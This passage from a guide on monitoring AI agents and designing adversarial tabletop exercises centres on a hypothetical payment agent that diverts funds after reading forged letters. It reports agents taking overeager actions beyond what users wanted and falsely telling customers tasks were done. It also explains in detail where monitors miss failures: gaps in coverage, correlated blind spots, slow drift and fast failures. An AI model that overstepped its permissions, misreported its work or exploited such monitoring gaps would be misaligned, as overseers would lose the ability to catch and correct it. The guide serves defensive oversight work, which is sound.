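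A published test of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows how coverage and sensitivity combine. In the agent's auto mode, classifiers (programs that sort actions into allowed and blocked) approve its steps in place of the user. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test of this mode with routine jobs such as deleting old code branches and restarting services. The agent took 253 actions. Auto mode should have blocked 142 of them but let 115 (81%) through. The reported rates imply that only 91 of the 142 reached the third tier of checks, a coverage of 64%, and that the system blocked 27 of those 91, a sensitivity of 30%. Multiplying the two gives 19%, the share of the 142 that the system blocked. Even a perfect classifier at the third tier would have missed more than a third of the 142, because those actions never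 reached it.

Anthropic's own test of auto mode gave a miss rate of only 17%. The two results need not conflict, because Anthropic used real cases from its own records, whereas the testers varied how vague the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. A sensitivity figure applies only to the monitor and the set of cases used to measure it, so the wholesaler can't take one from a supplier's brochure. It also shouldn't judge how well the reviewer would catch falsified bank details by the reviewer's success with duplicate invoices. At nuclear sites, analysts estimate detection probabilities through performance testing, according to slides by Sandia National Laboratories (2015).

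### False alarms and the queue for reading them

Suppose the wholesaler adds an automatic monitor that examines every payment. It flags 60% of diverted payments and 1% of honest ones. On an average day it raises 5 × 0.6 = 3 true alerts and 1,995 × 0.01 ≈ 20 false ones, so about 13% of its alerts are true. The chance of at least one true alert on the first day is 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%.

Honest payments outnumber diverted ones by 399 to 1, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces about four false alarms for every diverted payment. The rarer the failure, the smaller the share of alerts that are true, even if the monitor stays the same. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives measured figures for a different failure, in which an agent tells a customer it has completed a task when it hasn't. Advani trained a simple classifier to recognise such runs from their wording and asked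 how many a human reviewer would find by reading only the most suspicious runs.

| Share of runs flagged for review | Share of false claims caught | Share of flagged runs that were false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

These figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the test were false claims, which is partly why half of the flags in the middle row are right. At the wholesaler, where only 0.25% of payments are diverted, a monitor with the same error rates would be right in only 3% of its alerts. It would raise between three and four true alerts a day and about 107 false ones.

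Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by accepting more misses, or the reverse. The blog gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for auto mode, whose first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of actions in ordinary use and missed 6.6% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. The full pipeline cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At these rates, the wholesaler's 2,000 payments a day would produce about 170 false alerts with the first stage alone and eight with the full pipeline. The miss rates come from only 52 real overeager actions, so the 17% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

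False alarms use up the time budget because somebody has to read them. If each alert takes the wholesaler's clerk 15 minutes, a day's 23 alerts take almost six hours. If she can spare only three hours a day, she reads 12 alerts and the backlog grows by 11. After two working weeks, a new alert waits behind about 110 others, which is more than nine days' work. How long an alert waits then depends mostly on the monitor's false-alarm rate, so making the monitor more sensitive may slow containment.

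Security operations centres, where analysts watch company networks, have struggled with this for years. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that analysts' workload increases significantly when detection rules match a general characteristic in the hope of wider coverage, fire repeatedly without limit, or don't separate successful attacks from failed ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues collected alerts from a working centre for *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* because earlier research had relied on user studies and there was little quantitative evidence on overload. Since hard numbers are scarce, a team should count its own alerts for a fortnight.

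The people who read the alerts also make mistakes. Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2014) uses a formula for nuclear sites that separates the chance that a sensor triggers from the chance that a guard interprets the alarm correctly. The wholesaler's clerk learns from experience that about seven out of eight alerts are false alarms, often because a supplier really has changed banks. If she dismisses one true alert in three, *p* falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the chance of catching the failure on the first day falls from 99% to 92%.

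That is still a high chance. The times are much worse (again, all illustrative):

| Step | Longest time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1 day | The monitor checks each day's payments in one batch at night |
| Reading | 2 days | The clerk goes through the alerts every second day |
| Decision and freeze | 1 day | The head of finance decides quickly, but the bank acts on the next working day |
| Total | 4 days | |
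| Time budget | 3 days | The bank can't recall older payments |

Containment can therefore come a day too late. The reading and the freeze use up all three days before the limit, so an alert would have to arrive at the moment of payment. In the slow case, the company has a 99% chance of getting a true alert but no chance of saving the first payments. It could still recall the later ones, so the plan would limit the loss without preventing it. Even if the monitor caught every diverted payment, the total would still be four days.

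### Monitors that miss the same cases

The 99% figure also assumes that the monitor catches or misses each of the five payments independently. Suppose it flags payments to accounts outside the supplier's country, and its sensitivity is 60% because 60% of past frauds used such accounts. If one fraudster is behind all five payments and uses a single account, the monitor catches all of them if the account is abroad and otherwise misses them all. The chance of a true alert on the first day is then only 60%. It is still 60% after three days and 15 payments, although the formula for independent events gives more than 99.99%.

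Most failures of one agent probably fall between these extremes, since the same cause tends to produce similar errors. The team can calculate the chance both ways and use the lower result as the safer estimate. If the plan works only when the higher result is correct, someone should find out what the monitor can't detect.

People make the same mistake when they count several monitors. Two monitors that each catch 60% of failures would together catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% if their misses were independent, but only 60% if they missed the same cases. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) offers a rare measurement, made by running two statistical detectors on 1,002 agent runs with planted failures, such as endless loops and corrupted data. One detector followed how each run developed over time, and the other measured how unusual each step was.

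| | Second detector caught it | Second detector missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First detector caught it | 372 | 273 |
| First detector missed it | 57 | 300 |

The first detector caught 64% of the failures and the second 43%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 204 failures, but both missed 300. The second detector caught only 57 of the 357 failures that the first had missed, or 16%, so a team that expected it to catch 43% of them would have greatly overestimated its contribution. These figures come from a preprint by a single author who planted the failures himself, and detectors' misses may overlap more or less in other systems. Still, one would expect some overlap when two detectors read the same data.

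Monitors that use different evidence can do better. Dubey also had a language model judge the runs. It recognised all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted data. A statistical monitor caught all the corrupted-data cases. The judge should not rely on the agent's own account. In Advani's tests, with 10% of runs flagged, the best language-model judge caught 13% of the false claims, while the simple classifier caught 72%. Advani found that the judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of success, but such messages are typical of these failures. The payment agent's note about a supplier's confirmation could therefore mislead a model as easily as it misleads the clerk.

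The wholesaler's reviewer may have a similar problem. She compares the account number on a payment with the one in the register, and they match because the agent changed the register first. Her sensitivity could then fall from 90% to almost nothing for this failure. Dubey concludes more generally that no monitor can detect a wrong but well-formed number from the agent's activity alone. The monitor needs an outside source to check the number against, such as a phone number for the supplier that the agent can't edit.

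### Failures that are too slow or too fast

Some failures never produce a striking event. An agent may grow slightly less careful each week, or divert one payment a month instead of five a day. With a *p* of 0.018, the reviewer has only a 20% chance of catching at least one of twelve monthly diversions, and by then the bank can recall none of the earlier payments. For such failures, a budget expressed in money is more useful. The reviewer catches one diverted payment in 56 on average, so at an assumed 4,000 euros each, the company would lose about 220,000 euros before she found the first.

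The usual way to detect a gradual change is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations so that a persistent one becomes visible. Each day, the monitor adds to a running total the amount by which the day's figure exceeds the normal one, then subtracts a small allowance for chance. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. Suppose the wholesaler normally gets two complaints a day about missing payments, and the number rises to three. An alarm set at six complaints a day would never go off. With an allowance of half a complaint, the running total grows by 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 a day and reaches a threshold of 4 on the eighth day. This is too late to recall the first payments but far earlier than anyone would have noticed the change from the daily figures.

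Dubey uses a CUSUM in his detectors and still reports that slow drift escapes every monitor that looks for surprising steps, because each step closely resembles the one before. Abrupt changes of goal were much easier to detect, with 66% to 86% caught in four of five sets of runs. Comparing the agent with a fixed reference, such as its first month in use, helps because a monitor that learns from last week's behaviour will miss any change that happens slowly enough. The team has to recalibrate after every change of model, however. When Dubey ran a monitor calibrated for one language model on another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs.

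Other failures leave people no time to respond. On a benchmark built by other researchers, Dubey found that 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the first error. Neither of his two detectors caught any of those at the permitted rate of false alarms. The first detector caught about half of the failures that went on for nine steps or more, but only 7% lasted that long. If the wholesaler switched to instant transfers, its time budget could shrink from three days to less than a minute, and no staff rota could respond that quickly.

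Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes automated monitors that follow an agent's behaviour in real time and either stop it or call a person. According to the paper, these monitors are most needed where the stakes are high, where the agent has wide freedom to choose its tools, and where its actions are irreversible, such as starting a financial transaction. The paper also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators. If a failure happens too fast for a person to read the alert and decide what to do, the plan needs an automatic stop or a measure that prevents the action in the first place.

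Auto mode, for example, checks an action before it happens. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the system aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, the agent has to ask the user for approval. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. The comparison is fair because the alternative to auto mode is often an average user who clicks through one prompt after another. But that user is a low standard, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

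An automatic stop makes false alarms more harmful. When the wholesaler's monitor only raises alerts, its 20 daily mistakes take up some of the clerk's time. If it stopped the payments instead, 20 honest suppliers a day would have to wait for their money, and the head of finance would probably switch off the automatic stop within a week. Fixed checks can be more precise than statistical monitors. Dubey wrote checks that recalculate an agent's stated total from the data it received and confirm that it took every required step. They caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, and 93% in a later set with none in 64. The statistical monitor caught 54% of failures in the first set and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. Even so, checks with a true false-alarm rate of a little over 2% could raise none in 127 runs, and that rate could mean more than 40 stopped payments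 a day at the wholesaler.

Srikumar, the lead author of Partnership on AI's report, argues that relying on constraints alone means assuming that people can predict failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures they can't predict. This is a good reason to keep monitors in general, but the argument is weaker for a failure that the team has already described in writing. The wholesaler fears payments to changed accounts, so it can hold the first payment to any such account until someone has called the supplier. It can use this hold without estimating sensitivity, but the agent must not be able to lift it.

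## Designing the tabletop exercise

The calculation for the wholesaler assumes that the clerk reads her alerts every second day, that the head of finance decides quickly, and that he knows whom to call at the bank. A tabletop exercise can check such assumptions, but only if the people involved have to discover the failure themselves. Often the facilitator opens by announcing that the payment agent has been sending money to strangers, so the group discusses what to do but doesn't learn whether anyone would have noticed.

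An *adversarial* exercise differs in two ways. First, one participant, the *adversary player*, decides how the failure unfolds and steers it towards whatever the plan would miss. Second, responders learn only what a named monitor would have reported to them, and no sooner than the report would have arrived. The adversary player need not represent an attacker, because an accident, such as a misread invoice, can also unfold in ways that nobody is monitoring.

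Setting two teams against each other does not by itself test whether operators would notice an attack. The US Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes an exercise in which four to eight specialists plan cyberattacks on a military system while another team plans the mission that depends on it. The specialists then present each attack to everyone, including its target and timing, and both teams discuss how likely it is to succeed and what could prevent it. This finds weaknesses efficiently because the operators can suggest better openings for an attack as they listen. But they hear about each attack before they consider their defences, so the exercise can't establish whether they would have noticed it.

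### Who takes part

The responders in the exercise should be the people who would have to act in a real failure. In-Q-Tel's exercise about a biased deepfake detector instead assigns its players seven roles, from data scientist to deputy director. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes how students at the US National Defense University played it in September 2023. The student who played the deputy director chose to take on an extra responsibility, building a candid working culture. Another felt that the group had decided more slowly because its members came from different seminars and knew little about one another. Neither matters in a class on military ethics, but both would spoil a test of a monitoring plan, which is about what each person may decide and how long they take. At the wholesaler, the clerk and the head of finance therefore play themselves, and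 the engineer who set up the agent is there to stop it.

The adversary player should know the system well and have no part in the response. The Department of War considers the opposing team's leader the most important person in its exercise, asks for experience in both attack and defence, and suggests adding engineers who know the system. The wholesaler has one candidate, the colleague from IT security. Knowing how the office works matters more than hacking skills for this failure, so she first spends an hour with a buyer who knows how suppliers write when they change banks.

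The adversary player should start from the harm rather than look for a way round each control in turn, since a forged letter can divert money without getting round any control. *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, contrasts the control-by-control approach with one based on systems theory, in which the opposing team designs attacks to induce the system's most harmful behaviour.

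The *keeper of evidence* knows which logs exist, what an entry looks like and how long it takes to retrieve one. When a player asks for information, the keeper answers with what the real system would contain and advances the clock by the time the search would take. At the wholesaler, the database administrator has this role. Because memory is unreliable, he finds a real example of each kind of entry the scenario involves before the exercise. If he can't find one, the players don't get that information.

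The facilitator runs the clock, hands out information and settles disputes. *Test your scenario* (2026), a guide for businesses from Australia's National AI Centre, lets anyone in the organisation take this role, regardless of seniority or expertise. That works because the guide provides finished material for the facilitator to use as written. The Department of War, whose exercise is much less scripted, encourages teams to recruit a facilitator who has taken part in one before. In the wholesaler's exercise, the keeper of evidence supplies the technical knowledge, but the facilitator must be willing to interrupt the head of finance.

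Observers take notes and otherwise don't take part. The Department of War recommends at least four notetakers for exercises with more than 25 participants, asks them to note the time every five or ten minutes, and lets them halt the discussion when something is unclear. The wholesaler needs only one notetaker, who records each decision, the scenario time at which it was made, and the information it was based on.

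Nobody who wrote the monitoring plan or built one of its monitors should write the scenario, because they will probably choose a failure they already had in mind. Anyone who will respond in the exercise has to stay away from the scenario too. Both rules exclude the wholesaler's engineer, so the colleague from IT security writes the scenario and the keeper of evidence checks her facts.

But the responders helped choose the feared failure, so they will suspect falsified bank details from the first minute. The facilitator therefore needs to require anyone who wants to look something up to name the alert, phone call or routine task that would have made them look. A clerk who says "I'd check the register for recent changes" may do so only if she checks it every week anyway, or if something has just given her a reason to.

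### The question and the hidden timeline

The four main objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* begin with the verbs "explore", "examine", "identify" and "assess". These suit a meeting of many organisations that want to learn how to work together, but they are of little use for testing a plan because a team can't fail them. The objective should instead be a question whose answer may be no.

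The wholesaler asks whether the bank will recall the first payment in time if the payment agent starts paying genuine invoices into falsified accounts on a Monday morning. The plan passes if someone with the authority tells the bank to recall the payment early enough, acting on information from a monitor that exists today. The team is considering a hold on payments to changed accounts, but it tests the plan without one.

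The adversary player then writes the *hidden timeline*, the true course of the failure. Only she, the facilitator and the keeper of evidence see it. For each step, she records the trace it leaves and who would learn of it. All times and figures are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | Trace | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | The agent reads forged letters and enters the same foreign account for five suppliers | Changed entries in the register | Nobody, because no monitor checks changes to the register |
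| Monday 09:20 | The agent makes the first of the day's five diverted payments | Payment record | The reviewer, if the payment is in her 2% sample, but the account number matches the register |
| Tuesday 02:00 | The nightly check flags all five payments because the account is abroad | Five alerts among about 20 false ones | The clerk, when she next reads alerts on Wednesday |
| Thursday 09:20 | The bank can no longer recall the first payment | None | Nobody |
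| Two weeks later | A supplier asks where its money is | Phone call | The clerk |

The timeline leaves out the responses because the players will supply them. Writing the timeline can itself be instructive, since the adversary player has to fill in the last column for every step and ends up writing "nobody" sooner than most people would expect.

This timeline gives the players a chance. On Wednesday the clerk starts with the oldest alerts at 09:00 and spends 15 minutes on each. Even if all 20 false ones come first, she reaches a true one at 14:00. If the head of finance decides that afternoon, the bank acts when it opens at 09:00 on Thursday, 20 minutes before the limit. The adversary player didn't use the slowest case from the calculation because the team already knows that the plan would then be a day too late, whatever the players decided.

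The players do not know when the point of no return falls, because knowing the deadline would make them hurry more than they would on an ordinary workday. They may well know that the bank can recall payments for three days, but they still have to work out when the first diverted payment left, as they would in a real case. If a player thinks to ask the bank, the keeper gives the bank's answer.

### What the players learn, and when

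An *inject* is a piece of information that the facilitator gives players at a set point. In an adversarial exercise, each inject needs an existing monitor, a time when that monitor would deliver it and a person who would receive it. For a diverted payment, the clerk's card uses the wording of the real alert, "account outside supplier's country", with a name and an amount. Only she gets the card, and if she tells no one, the head of finance doesn't know. An inject that begins "You discover that..." is unsuitable because the team wants to find out whether anyone would discover the problem.

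The cards should be on paper. The payment agent reads documents that suppliers email, so an emailed card about changed bank details could end up in its queue even if the subject line says "exercise".

The exercise has to include false alerts, or the true ones will stand out. The clerk gets all 25 cards for Monday's payments, 20 of them copied from real false alarms of the past month. One of these 20 concerns a supplier that really has changed banks and will stop delivering if its money is late. Without such a card, stopping everything at once would always be the right answer, and the players would soon work that out.

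True alerts should be no clearer than they are in reality. *Responding to the Unknown*, a simulation by the US think tank IST, gave players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control over an AI system at a leading laboratory, so they had to decide what to do before they knew whether there was an incident. At the wholesaler, a foreign account can mean fraud, a typing error or a supplier with a new parent company.

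When nobody knows whether a monitor would flag an event, it is more useful to play out both possibilities than to roll dice weighted by the monitor's estimated sensitivity. Rolling dice is fair, but a single roll reveals nothing about the plan. The group first assumes the monitor missed the event and plays on until some other signal arrives, then goes back and assumes the monitor flagged it.

The clock shows scenario time and moves to the next inject or a player's next action, whichever comes first. Larger jumps cause trouble because players who receive a summary of the past week can no longer act on the events as they happen. ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* (2026) describes an exercise that covered four weeks of cyberattacks and disinformation in three phases. The organisers concluded that time had been too short and that their situation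 reports illustrated the breadth of the attacks but did not let the players respond nimbly. Actions also take time on the clock. If the bank's fraud desk usually takes 40 minutes to answer the phone, a call to it takes 40 minutes of scenario time, even though the clerk has only said one sentence.

A decision-maker should be missing for part of the exercise. SANS, a security training company, describes an attack in which alerts fired, but at the wrong severity and over a weekend, so no one on call was paged. The wholesaler's adversary player can use a more ordinary absence. At noon on Wednesday, the facilitator asks the head of finance to leave the table because, in the scenario, he is on a flight until noon on Thursday. If nobody else may instruct the bank, it doesn't act until Friday morning, and all five of Monday's 4,000-euro payments are gone, a loss of about 20,000 euros. His deputy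 may approve payments, but the plan should have said whether she may also recall them.

Scenarios should describe only what happens and what someone could observe. "The agent enters a foreign account after reading a forged letter" is enough detail for the exercise. The team doesn't need to write down how to forge a convincing letter or which wording the agent trusts. The Department of War advises its opposing teams to discuss attacks conceptually, because technical details distract people who are unfamiliar with them. It also treats the weaknesses an exercise reveals as sensitive. A company should treat the hidden timeline the same way, because it amounts to a list of things the company would not notice.

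### Errors, attackers and agents acting on their own

The cause of the false bank details affects the clock, the injects and what the adversary player may do, so she has to rewrite the scenario if she chooses a cause other than forged letters.

Suppose that, after a change of model, the agent occasionally copies the wrong number from invoices that list two accounts, at first once a month and later once a week. The exercise clock now runs in weeks, and the injects are mostly ordinary figures, such as three complaints a day about missing payments instead of two. No single card is alarming, so the exercise tests how soon someone points out the pattern. A deadline for one payment makes little sense here, so the pass mark could be that the team finds the error before it has cost 40,000 euros or affected ten payments. The adversary player may choose an awkward error but has to decide beforehand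 how it will unfold, because a software error can't adapt to a clerk's suspicion.

Some exercises should cover errors that involve no attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 were of this kind. The figure covers only incidents reported in the media and predates today's agents, so the share may be different now. Still, it suggests that a team whose exercises always feature a hacker is preparing for the less common case.

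An outside attacker can adapt only to what he can see. The Department of War wants the opposing team to have roughly the information that the adversary could obtain with his expertise, time and resources. A fraudster might learn the names of the wholesaler's suppliers from its website, and he would notice if the money stopped arriving. He would not know that a check runs at 02:00 unless the scenario gives him a helper inside the company. He may also try to make the attack look like an accident, and the Department of War mentions attacks whose effects staff cannot distinguish from ordinary malfunctions. At the wholesaler, the forged letter might arrive the same week a real supplier announces a move.

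When the agent acts without instructions, the adversary player works from a list of what the agent can reach. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes an AI system's *affordances*, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its *permissions*, the authorisations it has to use them. The payment agent's affordances include emailed documents, the supplier register and the link to the bank. Its permissions are narrower, since it should amend an entry only when a supplier has written. In the scenario, the agent may exceed its permissions but may not acquire an affordance it lacks in reality. If the staff discuss their suspicions in a mailbox the agent reads, the adversary player may use those messages. The players also receive the agent's own notes as injects, and those notes may be wrong.

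None of the injects should reveal the cause early. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. The wholesaler's response will also depend on what the staff think the cause is. If they blame a forged letter, they will correct five entries, call the police and leave the agent running. If they blame the agent, they will stop it, delaying up to 2,000 legitimate payments a day.

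### What published exercises test

Designers can borrow a good deal from published AI exercises, although most have a different purpose. CISA's June 2024 exercise brought together more than 50 experts from government agencies and companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia to practise sharing information about an incident. In-Q-Tel's role-play opens with an incident report alleging that a deepfake detector performs badly. It takes 60 minutes according to Brennen, though the session at the National Defense University lasted more than 90. The National AI Centre offers three scenarios, about a chatbot that misleads customers, a possibly unfair recruitment tool, and a grant application with inaccurate citations.

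| Exercise | Length | Players | Injects | Purpose | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | 4 hours | More than 50 experts | Stages of one incident | Sharing information and responding together | Not among the main objectives |
| In-Q-Tel's role-play | 60 to 90 minutes | Seven assigned roles | Incident report, then plot twists | Deciding what to do about a faulty AI tool | Assumed |
| National AI Centre, 2026 | 60 minutes, half of it for injects | 3 to 5, including the facilitator | Fixed, for use as written | Finding gaps in governance | Discussed but not tested |
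| Department of War, 2026 | 1 to 3 days, plus months of preparation and analysis | Three teams | Attacks proposed by the opposing team | Finding and ranking risks to a mission | Discussed once the attack is known |

None of the four exercises tests whether a particular monitor would raise an alert in time. In-Q-Tel's comes closest to testing triage, because the opening report is only an allegation and the players must decide whether to believe it. The National AI Centre asks how the organisation identifies harm to customers, but it also tells facilitators to steer the discussion away from how the AI works.

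These choices suit what the organisers wanted. The companies in CISA's exercise have no monitors in common, so a scenario about one firm's alerts would have left most participants with nothing to do. But Lucas, an early supporter of the programme who reflects on the exercise in *Thoughts*, calls information sharing too broad a problem and argues that detection is where defenders make significant gains. He advises them to assume that someone has already broken in, and to shorten the time they take to detect, contain and recover from intrusions.

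A team testing a monitoring plan can reuse much of these designs, such as the National AI Centre's no-blame rule and follow-up questions. When someone says "We'd check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where to find it. The facilitator can question "We'd get an alert" in the same way. The team has to add the hidden timeline and the link between injects and monitors itself.

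### Surprise, length and the choice of facilitator

The National AI Centre suggests planning the exercise two weeks ahead but showing participants the scenario only on the day, which seems better for most teams than a surprise exercise. A surprise seems more realistic and shows who is available at short notice, but the only person who can call the bank may be missing, and fake alerts in real channels could lead someone to freeze real payments. To check whether the on-call engineer answers the phone at 02:25, the team can ring him one night. With advance notice, the clerk may clear her backlog the evening before, but the keeper of evidence can prevent this from distorting the result by using the backlog of an ordinary week.

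A single long session keeps up the pressure and gives players no chance to compare notes. Several short sessions are easier to schedule and leave time to find answers in between. The Department of War has participants answer some open questions overnight, before the next day's session. Splitting the exercise is riskier when the scenario is secret, because colleagues who have just received a puzzling alert will discuss it between sessions. The wholesaler would probably do best with one afternoon, including a break in which the keeper checks a disputed fact. An hour, as in the Australian guide, is enough to discuss who is responsible for what, but the clerk's 25 alerts alone could take up much of it.

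An outside facilitator has no stake in the plan and can ask naive questions without embarrassment, but costs money, has to sign a confidentiality agreement and doesn't know the staff's shorthand, such as their nickname for the nightly check. An insider knows the shorthand but may have to contradict the person who sets their salary. For the wholesaler, a warehouse manager is a reasonable compromise, since she doesn't report to the head of finance and has had no involvement with the payment agent. An outsider is worth the money if the plan's owner is also the most senior person in the room, or if an earlier exercise ended with everyone agreeing that nothing was wrong.

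### Keeping the adversary player within limits

An adversary player who can do anything will defeat every plan. She can have the agent change the register, delete the logs, imitate the head of finance on the phone and wait for a public holiday. The players will complain, with some justification, that they learned nothing. The Department of War's guide lists complaints about a lack of realism among the common problems of the department's exercises, and deals with them mainly through rules for the opposing team. The team's attacks must be "logically plausible" and based on technical information about the system, but nobody has to prove that they work. The team considers the simplest methods first, and writes down its assumptions and what is out of bounds. The guide's example, about a surveillance drone, excludes physical attacks and jamming.

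The same guide has the opposing team rate each attack by its cost and its chance of success. A small company can more easily count *lucky breaks*, meaning unlikely events that the failure depends on. The exercise might allow the adversary player one. If a course of events needs three independent breaks, each with a one in ten chance, it succeeds one time in a thousand. But the breaks may well be linked, and linked breaks should count as one, as when a single public holiday keeps the clerk away and closes the bank.

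It is harder to say whether she may steer an accidental error towards a gap in the plan, since real errors reach gaps only by chance. The answer depends on how often the agent acts. With 2,000 payments a day, the wholesaler can expect even a one-in-100,000 coincidence about every 50 days. Over a few years, its errors will have taken a great many courses by chance.

Limits can also make the plan too easy to pass. The Department of War warns of engineers who insist that their design is invulnerable, and of operators who dismiss attacks as implausible. It recommends that the opposing team ask "What would happen if...?" instead of announcing that an attack destroys something. If the players could veto any step by saying that it would never happen, the plan would always pass. The wholesaler therefore requires anyone who objects to a step to justify the objection. The engineer may say that the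 agent can't change five entries in one morning, but he has to name the control that prevents it, and the keeper of evidence looks for a record that the control has worked. If there is one, the adversary player takes the step back. Otherwise the facilitator lets the step stand, and the observer writes down the engineer's claim so that someone can test it later.

The adversary player should also give the facilitator the timeline before the exercise, marking two or three points where the failure may change course depending on what the players do. Committing to the timeline prevents her from inventing an obstacle each time they find a way forward, and the marked points keep the exercise less rigid than a fixed script. Rear Admiral Fadhil Abdul Rahman of the Malaysian armed forces warned in his opening remarks at ISIS Malaysia's exercise that scenarios which are too scripted or too comfortable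 amount to rehearsing for an ideal world.

The exercise should start with the simplest scenario. For the wholesaler, that means a forged letter, with no concealment and no lucky breaks. If the staff miss it, the adversary player's powers can't be the reason. If they catch it, she can use her lucky break in a second round.

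## Running and scoring the exercise

The wholesaler starts with the simplest version of its feared failure, in which forged letters lead the payment agent to change suppliers' bank details. Before anyone sees a card, the team has to agree on what counts as success. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, Kathy Hsu warns that one team may count an alert as success while another also expects investigation and containment. Hsu works for AttackIQ, a security vendor, but her point applies here, because the wholesaler's plan would pass on the first night if an alert were enough. The team therefore keeps to its original question of whether the bank will recall the first payment in time.

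The facilitator also puts a printed copy of the monitoring plan on the table. CISA's *Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise Tips* lists not having the plan at hand, or not consulting it, among common mistakes.

### The failure in six turns

The first turn starts at 09:10 on Monday, when the agent enters the same foreign account for five suppliers (all times and figures are illustrative). This changes five entries in the register, but no monitor examines it, so the keeper of evidence shows the players nothing. The facilitator asks what each of them would be doing. The clerk would be answering suppliers' emails and the engineer working on another project. Nobody has anything to decide, so the facilitator moves the clock forward ten minutes.

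At 09:20, in turn two, the agent pays the first genuine invoice into the false account. To give the plan its best chance, the facilitator assumes the payment falls into the reviewer's 2% sample. The keeper shows what the reviewer would see, a payment record and a register entry with the same account number. The players agree she would approve it. By evening the agent has diverted five payments of 4,000 euros each.

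Turn three takes place at 02:00 on Tuesday. The nightly check flags all five payments because the account is abroad, and the alerts go into the clerk's queue with 20 false ones. "We'd have known by Tuesday morning," says the head of finance. The facilitator asks the clerk when she would next open the queue. She reads alerts every second day and would next open it on Wednesday, so the keeper leaves the 25 cards face down. The players make no decisions, the agent diverts five more payments, and the clock moves to Wednesday at 09:00.

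In turn four the clerk works through the cards, spending 15 minutes of scenario time on each. At noon the facilitator sends the head of finance out of the room because his flight has left. The head of finance travels most weeks, so his absence doesn't use up the adversary player's lucky break. The false alerts happen to come first, so the clerk reaches a true one at 14:00. The next card concerns another supplier, and when she asks for both account numbers, the keeper reads out the same number twice. She rings one of the suppliers, which has not changed banks. By 14:30 she has decided that the company must get the money back.

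In turn five she needs someone who can instruct the bank. The agent has now made 15 diverted payments, and the only new signal is her report. She gets the head of finance's voicemail and turns to his deputy. The keeper shows them the plan's page on recalls, which names only the head of finance. The deputy may approve payments, but she won't recall any without him. The engineer offers to stop the agent, but she declines because that would delay payments to honest suppliers. She has the clerk correct the five entries by hand, which ends the diversions, and leaves the head of finance a message.

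Turn six begins at 09:20 on Thursday, when the bank can no longer recall the first payment. No signal shows this, so the keeper again shows nothing. The head of finance lands at noon and calls the bank at once, but the bank acts on the next working day, at 09:00 on Friday. It recalls the ten payments from Tuesday and Wednesday but cannot recall Monday's five, a loss of 20,000 euros. Counting from the first payment, the alert came on day one, the clerk read it on day three, and the bank froze the payments on day four, after the three-day limit.

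If the true alerts had been at the top of the queue, the clerk would have found one by 09:15 on Wednesday, while the head of finance was still in the office, and the bank could have acted just in time. The plan is unreliable because it works only if the queue happens to be in the right order.

Almost 53 of the 72 hours had passed before the clerk read a true alert. A CISA sample scenario about nearly the same harm leaves out this wait. In it, a bank calls a senior accountant to confirm a $50,000 transfer to a supplier's new offshore account, and he knows nothing about it. The scenario gives players good practice in responding, but they learn of the failure from a phone call that the wholesaler's bank might never make.

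### From "we would notice" to evidence

When the head of finance says they would have known by Tuesday morning, the facilitator asks which monitor would have alerted them, which log it reads, what its threshold is, who is on duty when the alert arrives, and when the monitor last fired.

The monitor is the nightly check, and its log is the day's payment file. The head of finance thought the check flagged every new account and is surprised to learn that the threshold limits it to accounts abroad. Nobody is on duty for alerts on Tuesdays. The keeper finds that the check last fired the night before the exercise, so it runs, but nobody can point to a real diversion it has caught.

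SANS suggests that security teams ask similar questions, such as whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, and when the organisation last replaced every password and key "for real rather than on paper". It also recommends timing how long it takes to find some of the answers. If the keeper needs 40 minutes to find out who is allowed to edit the supplier register, the staff would probably need at least as long in a real incident.

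Some answers, such as "If anything were wrong, suppliers would be calling," don't refer to any monitor. The UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) describes this reasoning as optimism bias, in which people take a lack of reports about a harm as confirmation that it isn't happening. In the hidden timeline, the first supplier calls after two weeks.

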